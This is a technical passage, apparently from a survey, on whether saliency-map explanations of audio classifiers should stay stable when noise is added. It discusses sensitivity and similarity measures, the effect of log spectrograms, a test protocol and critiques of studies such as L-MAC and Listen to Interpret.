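The researchers had first filtered the recordings, leaving only a faint residue of sound above the cut-off frequency. For normal breathing, occlusion still assigned most of the effect to frequencies above the cut-off. The classifier may have used the residue, perhaps because it differs between recording devices. Alternatively, the fill may have added sound to these nearly empty bands, and the classifier responded to that. Repeating the maps with a fill that matches the residue would help distinguish these explanations. The physicians' annotations cannot, because they mark when a sound occurs, not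 which frequencies the classifier should use.

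## Why should an explanation be stable under added noise, and how is that measured?

Tests with a known answer require a planted sound or marked event times, but a stability test needs neither. An experimenter adds a little hiss to the roadside recording, confirms that the classifier still reports a dog, computes the saliency map again and compares the two maps. The test works for any recording, but it tells us something about the map only if the map ought to stay the same. The usual argument that it should has three steps:

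1. The noise leaves the prediction unchanged.
2. The classifier therefore decides for the same reasons as before.
3. A faithful map shows those reasons, so it should stay the same too.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should have similar explanations, for two reasons. An explanation that is valid for one input should be roughly valid for nearby inputs. People may also want to use the explanation as a simple substitute for the model, to predict how the model will treat similar inputs. Subhash and colleagues add that users tend to assume this similarity anyway. If a saliency map for a recording of a faulty fan marks a band at 3 kHz, an engineer will expect the same band to matter in the next day's recording, and may repair the wrong part if it doesn't.

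### Cases in which the map ought to change

The second step is the weak one, because a classifier can give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose a network recognises barking by either a strong harmonic at 600 Hz or a faint rasp at 6 kHz, whichever gives the clearer evidence. In the clean recording, it uses the rasp. When added hiss covers the rasp, the network uses the harmonic instead and still answers "dog". A faithful map would move from 6 kHz to 600 Hz, and a map that stayed at 6 kHz would be wrong.

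Noise can also be evidence for the class. Adding hiss to a recording of light rain may raise the score for "rain", since rain sounds much like hiss. The map should then extend to the bins the hiss fills. The networks that García-Peguinho and colleagues tested often labelled noise-filled clips "white noise" or "static", so audio classifiers do treat noise as evidence. For classes such as rain, wind and static, a stability test can therefore penalise a map for changing correctly when noise is added.

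Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) generalize the objection in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points in a plane, then moved some test points slightly. The labels stayed the same, but for some points the activations inside the network moved far from their original values and close to those typical of the other class. They conclude that an explanation should change wherever the model's behaviour changes, even if the label does not.

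Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider a model that relies on an object in the picture and, for some inputs, on background noise. They think the map's purpose determines whether it should include the noise. Someone debugging the model needs to see everything that influenced the output, while someone who wants to learn about the subject itself needs only the evidence that the model uses consistently, and may even want a map that is more stable than the model. But a map limited to consistent evidence could hide a serious fault, such as a classifier recognising a factory's machines by the hiss of the microphones.

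### Ghorbani and colleagues' photographs

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, were the first to show that a barely visible change to an image can transform its saliency map without changing the prediction. They tested three explanation methods (the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT) on 512 photographs that a convolutional network classified correctly. DeepLIFT is a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation that measures contributions relative to a reference input.

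The simplest test raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 at random, which is about 3 per cent of the usual range of 0 to 255. For every method tested, on average fewer than 300 of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Two unrelated maps of a 224 by 224 pixel picture would share about 20 of their top 1,000.

They also searched for the most damaging change of the same size, in up to 300 small steps. One search lowered the map's values at the pixels that had ranked highest, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third moved the map towards a chosen region. In one example, the map for a truck moved to a cloud above it. These searches changed the maps far more than random noise did. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

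For recordings with added hiss, the random test is the relevant one, because hiss is not designed to alter the map. The overlap of under 30 per cent in that test is less alarming than it seems. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues observe that random noise changed local pockets of the maps but did not substantially change their overall shape. A neighbouring pixel may have replaced a top pixel in the ranking, which makes little difference to somebody looking at the picture.

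A gradient map shows how the network responds to tiny changes around one input. An altered photograph is a different input, so its map may correctly show a different gradient. In that case, the explanation method works as intended, and the instability comes from the network.

### A flip with two bins

A classifier with two bins shows how this can happen. Let the class score be

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2),$$

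so that only the larger bin counts. At (1.00, 0.99) the score is 1.00 and the gradient map is (1, 0). Noise then moves the input to (0.99, 1.01). The score rises by only 0.01, to 1.01, but the map flips to (0, 1). Both maps report the gradient correctly.

However, the first map is misleading about changes of any size. It gives $x_2$ a value of 0, yet raising $x_2$ by 0.10 would raise the score by 0.09. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure this kind of error. For a map $S$ and a random change $I$ subtracted from the input, their infidelity is

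$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot S-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big],$$

the average squared difference between the change in score that the map predicts and the actual change. They show that if a map is much more sensitive to the input than the score is, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. This supports part of the case for stability without assuming that the classifier's reasons stay the same. A map that flips while the score hardly moves cannot accurately describe changes larger than the one that flipped it.

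Ghorbani and colleagues explain the effect of small changes with second derivatives. If $\delta$ is the change in the input and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the score, the gradient changes by about $H\delta$. For a plain weighted sum, $H$ is zero and the gradient map never changes. For a score $g(w\cdot x)$, a curved function $g$ of a weighted sum, every entry of the gradient changes by the relative amount

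$$(w\cdot\delta)\,\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}.$$

An attacker can move every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which makes $w\cdot\delta$ equal to $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. With 64,064 equal weights whose squares sum to 1, this is about $253\,\varepsilon$. Hiss of the same strength, with random signs, typically gives only about $\varepsilon$ because most of the changes cancel.

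But this formula cannot explain a change in ranking, since all the entries change by the same factor. Reordering the bins takes at least two competing parts, as in the maximum of $x_1$ and $x_2$, where $H$ is zero on both sides of the line $x_1=x_2$ and the whole change happens on the line. Networks with rectifiers contain many such boundaries, so Ghorbani and colleagues had to temporarily replace the rectifiers with a smooth function to compute their attacks.

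### Sensitivity measures

Write $E(x)$ for the map of input $x$, with the classifier and class fixed, and $x'$ for a slightly changed input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the local Lipschitz estimate, the largest ratio between the change in the map and the change in the input:

$$\hat{L}(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\frac{\|E(x')-E(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}.$$

In the two-bin flip, the map moves by $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ and the input by 0.022, which gives a ratio of 63. Two points closer to the crease, such as (1.000, 0.999) and (0.999, 1.000), give 1,000. The ratio has no upper limit, a problem that Yeh and colleagues point out for gradients of networks with rectifiers. They prefer maximum sensitivity, which leaves out the division:

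$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|E(x')-E(x)\|.$$

For the flip, this is 1.41 as soon as the radius $r$ reaches across the crease. A single bad point still determines the result, however, even if the map is steady everywhere else. Average sensitivity takes the mean over random changes instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\|E(x')-E(x)\|.$$

Subhash and colleagues note that this average is easy to estimate from random samples. It also suits recordings better, since hiss is random. Finding the maximum over 64,064 bins is infeasible, and any search gives only a lower bound. Even for small inputs, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola limited the search to 200 maps per input, and to 40 for the slower methods, LIME and SHAP.

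They found that methods based on masking were less stable than those based on gradients. In one example, adding noise to a handwritten digit barely changed the predicted probability but dramatically changed the LIME and occlusion maps. Part of LIME's change may come from its random masks, which also make the ratio grow without limit as $x'$ approaches $x$. Occlusion uses no random masks, so the noise must have caused the change in its map.

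A map that is the same for every input has a sensitivity of zero, the best possible value. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their results on ImageNet photographs show that stability and faithfulness can conflict. The explanation designed to minimise infidelity had the lowest infidelity (0.04), meaning it best predicted changes in the score, but it also had the highest maximum sensitivity (1.33). Integrated gradients had an infidelity of 0.24 and a maximum sensitivity of 0.93.

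Sensitivity also depends on the scale of the map, since multiplying every entry by ten multiplies the sensitivity by ten. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use the percentage change in each entry. They divide it by the change in one of three things: the input, the network's hidden activations or its output logits. For the hidden activations $R$, the measure is

$$\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{E(x)-E(x')}{E(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{R(x)-R(x')}{R(x)}\right\|,\ \epsilon\right)},$$

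where the divisions inside the bars go entry by entry, $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and only inputs with an unchanged label count. This takes the objection to the second step into account, because a map may change a lot if the activations do too. But percentages are awkward for saliency maps, which often have many entries near zero. If a bin's value rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, that is a change of 900 per cent, although neither value matters. Agarwal and colleagues tested their measures on tables of personal data, such as credit records, where each input has far fewer entries than a spectrogram.

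Whether maps count as more stable can also depend on the denominator. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately misleading inputs, made maps more stable relative to the input but could make them less stable relative to the output, possibly because the network's output changes less, so the same change in the map is divided by a smaller number.

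### Rank correlation, overlap and cosine similarity

Other measures compare two maps directly. Spearman's rank correlation orders the $n$ bins of each map by value and takes the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of bin $i$. Without ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Rank correlation is 1 when two maps put the bins in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest bins that the maps have in common, and Shen and colleagues use it to compare model copies. Cosine similarity, $\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$, compares the pattern of two maps $a$ and $b$ but ignores their overall strength. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), which scores the expected change in a map under small random noise, likewise distinguishes ordinary distance, which captures absolute changes, from cosine distance, which emphasises relative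 importance.

Take a map with the values (0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04), and three maps that might replace it after noise.

| Map after the noise | Distance | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.48, 0.32, 0.04, 0.06, 0.10) | 0.09 | 0.60 | 100% | 0.99 |
| (0.25, 0.15, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02) | 0.30 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| (0.50, 0.04, 0.10, 0.06, 0.30) | 0.37 | 0.10 | 50% | 0.81 |

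In the first row, only unimportant bins have changed places, yet the rank correlation falls to 0.60. Most bins of a real spectrogram may be unimportant, so changes in their order can dominate this measure. In the second row, the whole map is half as strong, which changes only the distance. The third row shows a real change, since the last bin has taken the place of the second most important one. None of the measures accounts for how far a value has moved. A peak that shifts by one frame of 10 milliseconds can affect them as much as one that jumps to the other end of the clip. The shift in the centre of mass, which Ghorbani and colleagues also report, distinguishes these cases.

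Results for chest X-rays show how much these choices matter. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) kept the input the same and compared each network's maps before and after further training. They used two relatives of Grad-CAM on three networks with similar accuracy, and measured overlap as the intersection over union of the pixels marked by each map.

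| Network | LayerCAM, overlap | LayerCAM, correlation | Grad-CAM++, overlap | Grad-CAM++, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |

Elangovan and Ting emphasise that InceptionV3 is the most stable network by overlap with one explanation method, while DenseNet201 is the most stable with the other. They conclude that a claim about stability must name the method, and that a general claim needs several methods. But the choice of measure affects the ranking even more than the choice of method. With either method, ranking the networks by correlation exactly reverses their ranking by overlap.

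The size of the marked area may be the reason. They scaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and marked every pixel above 0.2, so a diffuse map can mark most of the picture. Two unrelated masks that each cover 80 per cent of a picture have an expected overlap of about 0.67. Marking a fixed number of top bins instead makes the overlap expected by chance the same for every map.

### Small noise can be a large change in a log spectrogram

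For photographs, researchers usually add noise to the pixel values the network receives. For audio, a listener hears noise in the waveform, but the classifier receives the logarithm of the spectrogram, and a small change in one can be a large change in the other.

Take a spectrogram of 100 bins in which 10 have a power of 1,000 and 90 have a power of 0.001. Add noise with a power of 1 in each bin. The signal has a total power of about 10,000 and the noise a total of 100, so the SNR is 20 dB. If we ignore phases and simply add the powers, the result is:

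| Bins | Power before | Power after | Level before | Level after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 loud | 1,000 | 1,001 | 30 dB | 30.004 dB | 0.004 dB |
| 90 quiet | 0.001 | 1.001 | −30 dB | 0.004 dB | 30.004 dB |

The noise has a hundredth of the signal's power, yet it moves 90 per cent of the classifier's inputs by 30 dB and reduces the contrast between loud and quiet bins from 60 to 30 dB. Phase changes these figures only slightly, since noise of exactly this power shifts a loud bin by up to 0.28 dB either way. The SNR would have to be about 56 dB to keep the quiet bins from changing by more than 1 dB.

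Many systems add a constant before taking the logarithm, which can reduce the effect considerably. With a constant of 1, the quiet bins in this example rise by only 3 dB. Background sound also reduces the effect. The roadside recording has traffic in most of its bins, so faint hiss changes it less than it would change a studio recording. The effect is largest in recordings padded with digital silence, such as the spoken digits of Becker and colleagues.

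This calculation weakens the argument for stability at ordinary noise levels. If a classifier recognises barking partly by the silent gaps between barks, noise at 20 dB may fill those gaps while leaving the barks almost unchanged. The prediction may hold, but the input is now very different, so there is little reason to expect the same map.

Some maps will change under noise even if the classifier's way of deciding stays the same. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the levels in decibels, and a quiet bin has a weight of 0.1. If noise raises that bin from −30 dB to about 0 dB, gradient times input goes from −3 to almost 0, while the plain gradient stays at 0.1. Neither result is wrong, because the two methods measure different things.

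The sensitivity ratio also depends on where one measures the change in the input. The same map may look very unstable when its change is compared with the small change in the waveform, but steady when compared with the change in the log spectrogram. Reports of stability for audio should therefore include both the SNR and the change at the classifier's input.

### A protocol for recordings

The measures and objections above suggest the following procedure.

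1. Add noise to the waveform at several SNRs, for example 60, 40, 20, 10 and 0 dB, with several random draws at each level. Compute the spectrogram afresh and record how far its bins have moved.
2. Keep the clips whose predicted class stays the same. Report how many these are and how much the class score changed.
3. Compute the maps for the same class with and without noise, and compare them by top-$k$ overlap, cosine similarity and at least one measure of how far the map has moved.
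4. Run the explanation method twice on the clean recording and compare those two maps in the same way. Subtract the variation between reruns from the variation under noise.

The second step is necessary because a map can be expected to change when the prediction does. But an unchanged label is a weak condition, since the probability of "dog" could fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the top class. The filter also selects easier clips as the noise gets stronger, because only recordings with clear evidence keep their label at 0 dB. To compare noise levels fairly, one can report separate results for the clips that pass at every level. Elangovan and Ting kept only the 2,430 of 3,354 images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after the extra training. For a stability test, it makes more sense to keep every clip whose prediction stays the same, including incorrect predictions,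 since people often want an explanation of a mistake.

The fourth step matters for any method that uses random numbers. Suppose two LIME maps of the same clean recording share 60 per cent of their top bins, while maps of the clean recording and a noisy copy share 50 per cent. Only 10 of the 50 percentage points of disagreement come from the noise. Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline always gives the same map for the same recording, so if its overlap under noise is 70 per cent, the noise accounts for all 30 points of disagreement.

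| Method | Overlap between reruns | Overlap under noise | Loss due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Integrated gradients | 100% | 70% | 30 points |

Integrated gradients has the higher overlap under noise, but noise affects LIME less. A report should give all three numbers, not only the loss in the last column, because a method that returned random maps would have the same low overlap in both cases and therefore a loss of 0.

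A simple control is to run the same procedure on a map of the loudest bins. In the 100-bin example, the same ten bins remain the loudest after noise is added at 20 dB, so this map would have a perfect top-10 overlap. An explanation method's stability is unimpressive if it doesn't exceed that of the loudness map, and a method that is equally stable may be following the energy of the sound.

If a map changes under noise, the removal test suggested earlier for copies of a model can also check whether the classifier now relies on different bins. The test removes the same number of bins from the noisy recording using first the old map, then the new one. A clearly larger fall in the score with the new map suggests that it better reflects what the classifier uses in the noisy recording, though the result depends on the values that replace the removed bins.

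In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) avoid removing features by looking for the smallest change to certain features that alters the prediction. If the marked features matter, a small change to them should be enough, while the unmarked ones should need a larger change. The same test could be applied to a noisy recording to compare the bins marked by the old map with those marked by the new one.

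### A test on time series

*CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) used part of this procedure for time series, sequences of measurements such as a heart trace. Its explanation method learns short patterns that recur in the data and finds stretches of a series that match them, taking the rest of the series into account. It then computes a Shapley value for each stretch from the classifier's response when stretches are masked.

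They tested its stability on four artificial data sets of 800-value series. They added random noise with standard deviations from 0.005 to 0.1, shifted the series by one to five steps, or multiplied it by factors from 0.8 to 1.2. They kept only changes that left the predicted class the same. The table gives averages over the data sets and all strengths of each change.

| Change | Rank correlation | Top-$k$ intersection over union |
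|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.989 | 0.881 |
| Shift in time | 0.961 | 0.723 |
| Change of amplitude | 0.985 | 0.842 |

An intersection over union of 0.881 means that two sets of equal size share about 94 per cent of their members. Ghorbani and colleagues found an overlap of 30 per cent or less for photographs, but the two tests are hardly comparable. If the series have an average power of 1, the noise added to them was mild, with an SNR between 20 and 46 dB. The classifier also receives the series directly, so there is no logarithm to amplify the noise in quiet passages.

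The form of the maps also makes a high correlation easier to reach. Every moment in a stretch gets at least that stretch's absolute value, and moments outside all stretches get zero. Noise can therefore change the order of the moments only by altering the stretches or their values, whereas it can change every entry in a gradient map. Marking whole stretches may still be a sensible way to get a steadier map.

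The lower overlap for shifted series may not be a fault, because a correct map should move with the pattern. If the pattern moves three steps to the right and the second map is not moved back before the comparison, a marked block of 20 steps has an intersection over union of only 17/23, or 0.74. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the changed positions may explain the lower value. Maps for recordings should also be realigned before they are compared whenever the sound has moved in time.

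Zhang and colleagues do not report how much the explanations vary between reruns of the robustness test. Reruns with the same trained CoLaX model and exact Shapley values would agree perfectly, but a second model trained from a different random start might find different stretches. The test also doesn't include another explanation method, although they had already run integrated gradients on the same four data sets to compare accuracy. Putting those maps through the same noise would have shown how much of the 0.989 was due to CoLaX and how much to the mild noise.

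## What happens to explanations of audio classifiers when noise is added?

When noise is added to a recording, a faithful saliency map marks what the classifier relies on in the noisy version, while a stable map looks like the map of the clean version. A map can have either property without the other, though studies tend to treat them as the same. If the noise makes the classifier rely on different evidence, a faithful map has to change. A program that marks 600 Hz in every recording is perfectly stable, but its maps don't explain the classifier's decisions.

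### A rooster in white noise

Parekh and colleagues illustrated how Listen to Interpret handles noise by producing its audible extracts for corrupted ESC-50 clips. They corrupted the clips by either adding white noise at 0 dB or mixing in a clip from another class. They had not trained the classifier or the interpreter on such clips.

On Parekh and colleagues' demonstration page, the classifier copes well with three animals in white noise. It gives "rooster" a probability of 0.964, "cat" 0.978 and "sheep" 0.998. The noise is much weaker in all three extracts than in the recordings, and the rooster extract consists mostly of the crow. The page also has four mixtures of two sounds:

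| Target clip | Clip mixed in | Classifier's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Crying baby | Dog | 0.713 |
| Crying baby | Dog | Crying baby | 0.998 |
| Church bell | Rooster | Church bell | 0.999 |
| Dog | Cat | Dog | 0.999 |

In the mixture of a dog and a crying baby, the extract for "dog" is almost entirely the dog, with a faint trace of the baby near the end.

Parekh and colleagues take the rooster extract as a strong indication that the classifier relied on the crow and not on the noise. They are probably right, but the main reason to think so is the classifier's probability of 0.964, not the extract. The crow must be responsible for that probability unless this classifier labels any hiss "rooster".

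The extract is weaker evidence, because it would probably sound fairly clean even if the noise had affected the answer. For "rooster", the interpreter always favours the components that accompany crowing. White noise fills all frequencies and would mostly activate broad components, such as those learned from recordings of water. The extract would therefore contain little of the noise, even if the noise had made the classifier more likely to answer "rooster". A more direct test would be to remove the selected components from the noisy clip and run the classifier again. Parekh and colleagues report this measurement for the ordinary test clips but not for the corrupted ones.

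A second explanation method, based on an information bottleneck, gave some support. It limits how much information passes through a hidden layer and finds where the prediction depends on that information most. In its saliency maps of the noisy rooster and sheep clips, the brightest moment coincided with the most emphasised moment in the extract for both clips. The two methods work so differently that they are unlikely to share a technical fault, although both could be highlighting the moment when the animal is loudest.

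The demonstration page also includes two mistakes made in white noise. The classifier labelled the crying baby "car horn" with a probability of 0.931, and a can being opened "glass breaking" with a probability of 0.437. All nine clips were hand-picked, so they show that clean extracts from noisy recordings are possible but not how often they occur.

### Where other sounds leak in

White noise is easy to separate from a crow because their spectra are so different, but real background sound is harder to separate. Parekh and colleagues found that in the noisy street recordings from New York, the extracts suppressed the background well for alert signals, dogs and music. In one clip with very faint horns, the extract brought out the most prominent horn, about five seconds in. In another, some background noise came through with the music.

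The extracts for human voices were worse because parts of other sources leaked into them. Parekh and colleagues call one of these extracts a poor interpretation because the voices in it are weak and other sounds dominate. The quality of extracts for engines, powered saws and machinery impacts varied from clip to clip, since these sounds resemble the background.

The journal version, by Parekh and colleagues, adds music from OpenMIC-2018, a collection of 20,000 ten-second clips labelled with 20 instruments. Instruments often start together on the beat, which makes them hard to separate. Bass and mallet percussion were still separated very well, and violin and guitar generally were too.

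A source-separation program would probably show the same pattern, since it also works best on sounds that differ from their surroundings. Leakage is also not always a fault, because the classifier may recognise engines partly by the rumble of the street.

An experimenter can't tell which of these happened by listening, but she can test it if she made the mixture herself. In the dog and baby mixture, for example, she could leave out the part of the cry that leaked into the extract and run the classifier again. If the probability of "dog" falls below 0.713, the cry was contributing and belonged in the explanation. If the probability rises or stays the same, including the cry was an error.

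### L-MAC at 3 dB

Paissan and colleagues measured faithfulness under noise on whole test sets. They mixed clips with white noise or recorded speech at a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 dB, which means the original clip had about twice the power of the added sound. Their classifier was trained on clips with background noise, but not white noise. On ESC-50, its accuracy was 79.3 per cent with added speech, about the same as in the main test, but only 38.6 per cent with white noise.

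The table gives the average increase (AI), the percentage of clips whose kept part scores higher than the whole clip.

| Collection and added sound | Classifier's accuracy | AI, L-MAC | AI, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50, white noise | 38.6% | 83.6 | 8.9 |
| ESC-50, speech | 79.3% | 70.8 | 20.4 |
| UrbanSound8K, white noise | 48.5% | 31.6 | 37.4 |
| UrbanSound8K, speech | 88.7% | 18.2 | 13.3 |

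L-MAC is far ahead on ESC-50, but Grad-CAM does better in white noise on UrbanSound8K, a dataset of city sounds. Training L-MAC's decoder for nearly the same quantity that the test measures therefore doesn't guarantee that L-MAC scores best.

AI is also a poor measure for comparing noise levels. For example, an extract of a bark that scores 0.70 counts as a failure if the clean recording scored 0.90, but as a success if noise lowers the recording's score to 0.40, even though the explanation is no better. On both collections, L-MAC's AI is higher with white noise than with speech, and this effect could account for at least part of the difference.

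The faithfulness drop (FF), the fall in the classifier's score when the marked part is removed, avoids this problem. On ESC-50 it was 0.33 for L-MAC with either white noise or speech added, and 0.28 for Grad-CAM. A mask that marks the whole recording got 0.34 with white noise and 0.35 with speech. L-MAC's masks had mean values of only 0.06 and 0.05, so removing a small part of the recording lowered the score nearly as much as removing all of it. Paissan and colleagues conclude that the rest of the recording mattered little to the classifier.

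This conclusion is safer for speech than for white noise. A classifier that gets most clips wrong in white noise may have little confidence in the class it picks, so removing an equally large part of the recording elsewhere might also change its prediction. Shifting each mask by a second or two and removing that part instead would show how much the position matters.

Another score, average gain, shows how much an extract can exaggerate the evidence for a class. It measures how far the kept part moves the classifier's score towards 1, as a share of the distance that remained, and counts clips whose score didn't rise as 0. L-MAC's average gain on ESC-50 was 56.1 per cent in white noise and 39.6 per cent in speech. Dividing by the share of clips whose score rose gives averages of about 67 and 56 per cent for those clips. A typical rise in white noise would therefore take a score from 0.40 to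 0.80. A user who listens to the extract hears a clearer example of the class than the classifier was given, because the extract keeps the evidence for the answer and leaves out whatever lowered the score.

### Explaining mostly wrong answers

L-MAC explains whichever class the classifier chose, so more than 61% of its explanations in white noise are for wrong predictions. Listeners can't judge these explanations by how closely they resemble the true sound. If the classifier mistakes a dog's bark in noise for a crackling fire, a recording of the dog would be a bad explanation even if it sounded pleasant, while a few crackles of hiss might be a good one.

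The averages also combine explanations of correct and wrong answers, which a user would want to keep apart. With speech, the score rose for 70.8 per cent of clips and the classifier was wrong about only 20.7 per cent, so at least half of all clips had both a correct answer and an extract that raised its score. With white noise, the same subtraction gives a minimum of only 22 per cent. We can therefore learn a good deal about explanations of correct answers from the speech result, but the white-noise result is largely about errors.

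ESC-50 includes natural soundscapes and water sounds, some of which are close to hiss. If the classifier mislabelled many noisy clips as one of these, it was using the noise itself as evidence, and a faithful mask would have to cover much of the spectrogram. Yet the average mask value in white noise was about as small as in speech. Perhaps the wrong labels were mostly for short, distinct sounds. Or the decoder, which is trained to keep masks small, may have produced a compact mask even though the evidence was spread over the whole clip. A list of the classifier's labels, with the mean mask size for each, would do much to distinguish these explanations.

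The large number of changed answers also limits what we could learn about stability from these clips. The classifier was right about at least 75 per cent of clips in the main test and 38.6 per cent here. If the clips were the same, white noise turned at least 36 in every 100 from right to wrong. The clean and noisy maps of such a clip explain different classes, so we shouldn't expect them to agree.

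### Noise shaped to move the map

Testing the stability of a saliency map alone requires keeping the classifier's answer fixed. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) did this with detectors of synthetic music. They added noise to 100 recordings from SONICS, a data set for this task, and designed the noise to change the saliency map but not the label. They used two explanation methods, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, and three detectors: VGGish, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST) and SpecTTTra, an attention-based network designed to follow long stretches of a song.

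The maps did move. Averaged over recordings, the relevance maps were concentrated at low frequencies before the noise and more diffuse after it. To compare the detectors, Kitłowski and colleagues gave each noisy recording a fragility score,

$$\Big(1-\frac{C+T}{2}\Big)\times Q,$$

where $C$ is the cosine similarity of the two maps, $T$ their top-10 overlap and $Q$ a sound-quality score from 0 to 1. The score is 0 if the label changes. With a similarity of 0.6, an overlap of 0.2 and a quality of 0.9, for example, it is 0.54.

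They tested three kinds of shaped noise on each of the three detectors and ranked the nine combinations from 1 (most fragile map) to 9 (most stable). AST's maps were the most fragile, with a mean rank of 3.00, followed by VGGish's with 4.17. SpecTTTra's were by far the most stable, with a mean rank of 7.83 out of a possible 8.

Kitłowski and colleagues suggest that noise affects SpecTTTra less because it tracks long-range patterns. They also conclude that attention-based networks are easier to steer than convolutional ones, based on a separate analysis of the directions in which the maps moved. The ranking doesn't support this as a general rule, since the most and least fragile detectors both use attention and the convolutional network ranks between them.

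Ranks also don't show how large the effect was, and the paper gives no raw similarities, so AST's maps might have kept most of their important bins or almost none. A low score can mean that the map barely changed, the label changed or the recording sounded bad. Poor sound quality may have lowered SpecTTTra's score, because its recordings had the lowest median quality of the three detectors on all six measures when the noise was designed to be inaudible.

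Those measures are computer programs, and no listeners took part. Two of them were made for speech, although the recordings are songs. PEAQ, a standard measure for audio in general, rates damage from 0 (imperceptible) through −2 (slightly annoying) to −4 (very annoying). The median for the supposedly inaudible noise was −0.41 for VGGish, which is excellent, but −2.00 for AST and −2.55 for SpecTTTra. By this measure, many listeners would notice the noise that changed AST's maps.

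The study also compared the ten recordings whose maps were easiest to change with the ten whose maps were hardest to change. The easy ones were dense and broadband, with more energy at high frequencies, like rock and electronic music. The hard ones had frequent silences and large differences in loudness, like classical and acoustic music. Kitłowski and colleagues suggest that dense music can hide more noise, so its map can be changed more before listeners hear the noise.

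Ordinary hiss could well have the opposite effect from shaped noise. At a given SNR, it changes the quiet bins of a log spectrogram most, so the saliency maps of the sparse recordings that resisted shaped noise may shift most in a noisy room.

### Why the worst noise says little about ordinary noise

Shaped noise and hiss of the same power can differ hugely in their effect on a map. As before, a small change $\delta$ in the $n$ input bins changes a gradient map by about $H\delta$. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, is the factor by which it stretches a change in one particular direction. The most damaging noise puts all its power into the direction with the largest factor, so it changes the map by

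$$\max_i|\lambda_i|\,\|\delta\|.$$

Random noise spreads its power over all $n$ directions, and its typical effect is

$$\|\delta\|\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i^2}.$$

The effect of an attack therefore depends on the largest eigenvalue, while the effect of random noise depends on a kind of average. The roadside clip has 64,064 bins. If a single direction has all the effect, as in the earlier weighted-sum example, the attack changes the map about 253 times as much as random noise of the same size. If 1,000 directions matter equally, the ratio is 8, and if all of them do, it is 1. Nobody can tell which case applies without measuring the network, so the result of an attack alone can't be used to predict the effect of hiss.

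A successful attack proves only that a damaging change exists. This matters if someone wants to deceive people who read the maps, for instance by making a detector of synthetic music point to the wrong passage. Ordinary background noise, such as the sound of a factory's ventilation, is not designed to mislead anyone or computed from the classifier's gradients.

Conversely, a map that barely changes under an attack with faint noise may still change a lot under ordinary noise, which is usually much stronger. The formulas above hold only for small changes, and hiss at 0 dB is not a small change to a log spectrogram. Random noise can't change a map more than the worst noise of the same size, but a search for the worst noise may not find it.

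Kitłowski and colleagues did not test random noise with the same loudness and spectrum as their shaped noise, which would have made the evidence more complete. Ghorbani and colleagues included a random change of the same size in their tests on photographs, but for audio it is still unknown how large the effect of shaped noise is relative to that of random noise.

### What is known about ordinary noise

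No published study appears to plot the similarity of audio saliency maps against SNR for random or environmental noise. The closest evidence comes from studies of photographs, brain recordings and the sounds of electric motors.

*SAM* (2020) added random noise to photographs and compared the gradient maps before and after. The average rank correlation between the two maps was about 36 times as high for classifiers trained to withstand deliberately misleading inputs as for ordinary ones. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the average for the ordinary classifiers must have been below 0.03, which means the noise almost completely reordered the pixels in their maps. Much of this reordering may be among unimportant pixels, but it shows that gradient maps can be very unstable even without an attacker.

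*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested two networks that classify electrical recordings of the brain, adding white noise at 0 and −5 dB. It used only recordings that the networks still classified correctly, which excluded cases where the noise changed the answer. The effect on the maps depended on the task. For two tasks involving real or imagined movement, the maps became more diffuse under the stronger noise. The maps for one of these tasks stayed focused on the centre of the head, while those for the other gained weight at the front. For a task based on the brain's response to an event, the focus stayed at the back, and for a task involving the eyes, the maps changed little.

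These are averages over all recordings of a class, so they may hide large shifts in the individual maps. If noise shifts each recording's map in a different random direction, the shifts largely cancel and the average stays in place. The average can also become diffuse while each map remains sharp. A stable average is therefore of little help to a user who wants to understand one recording.

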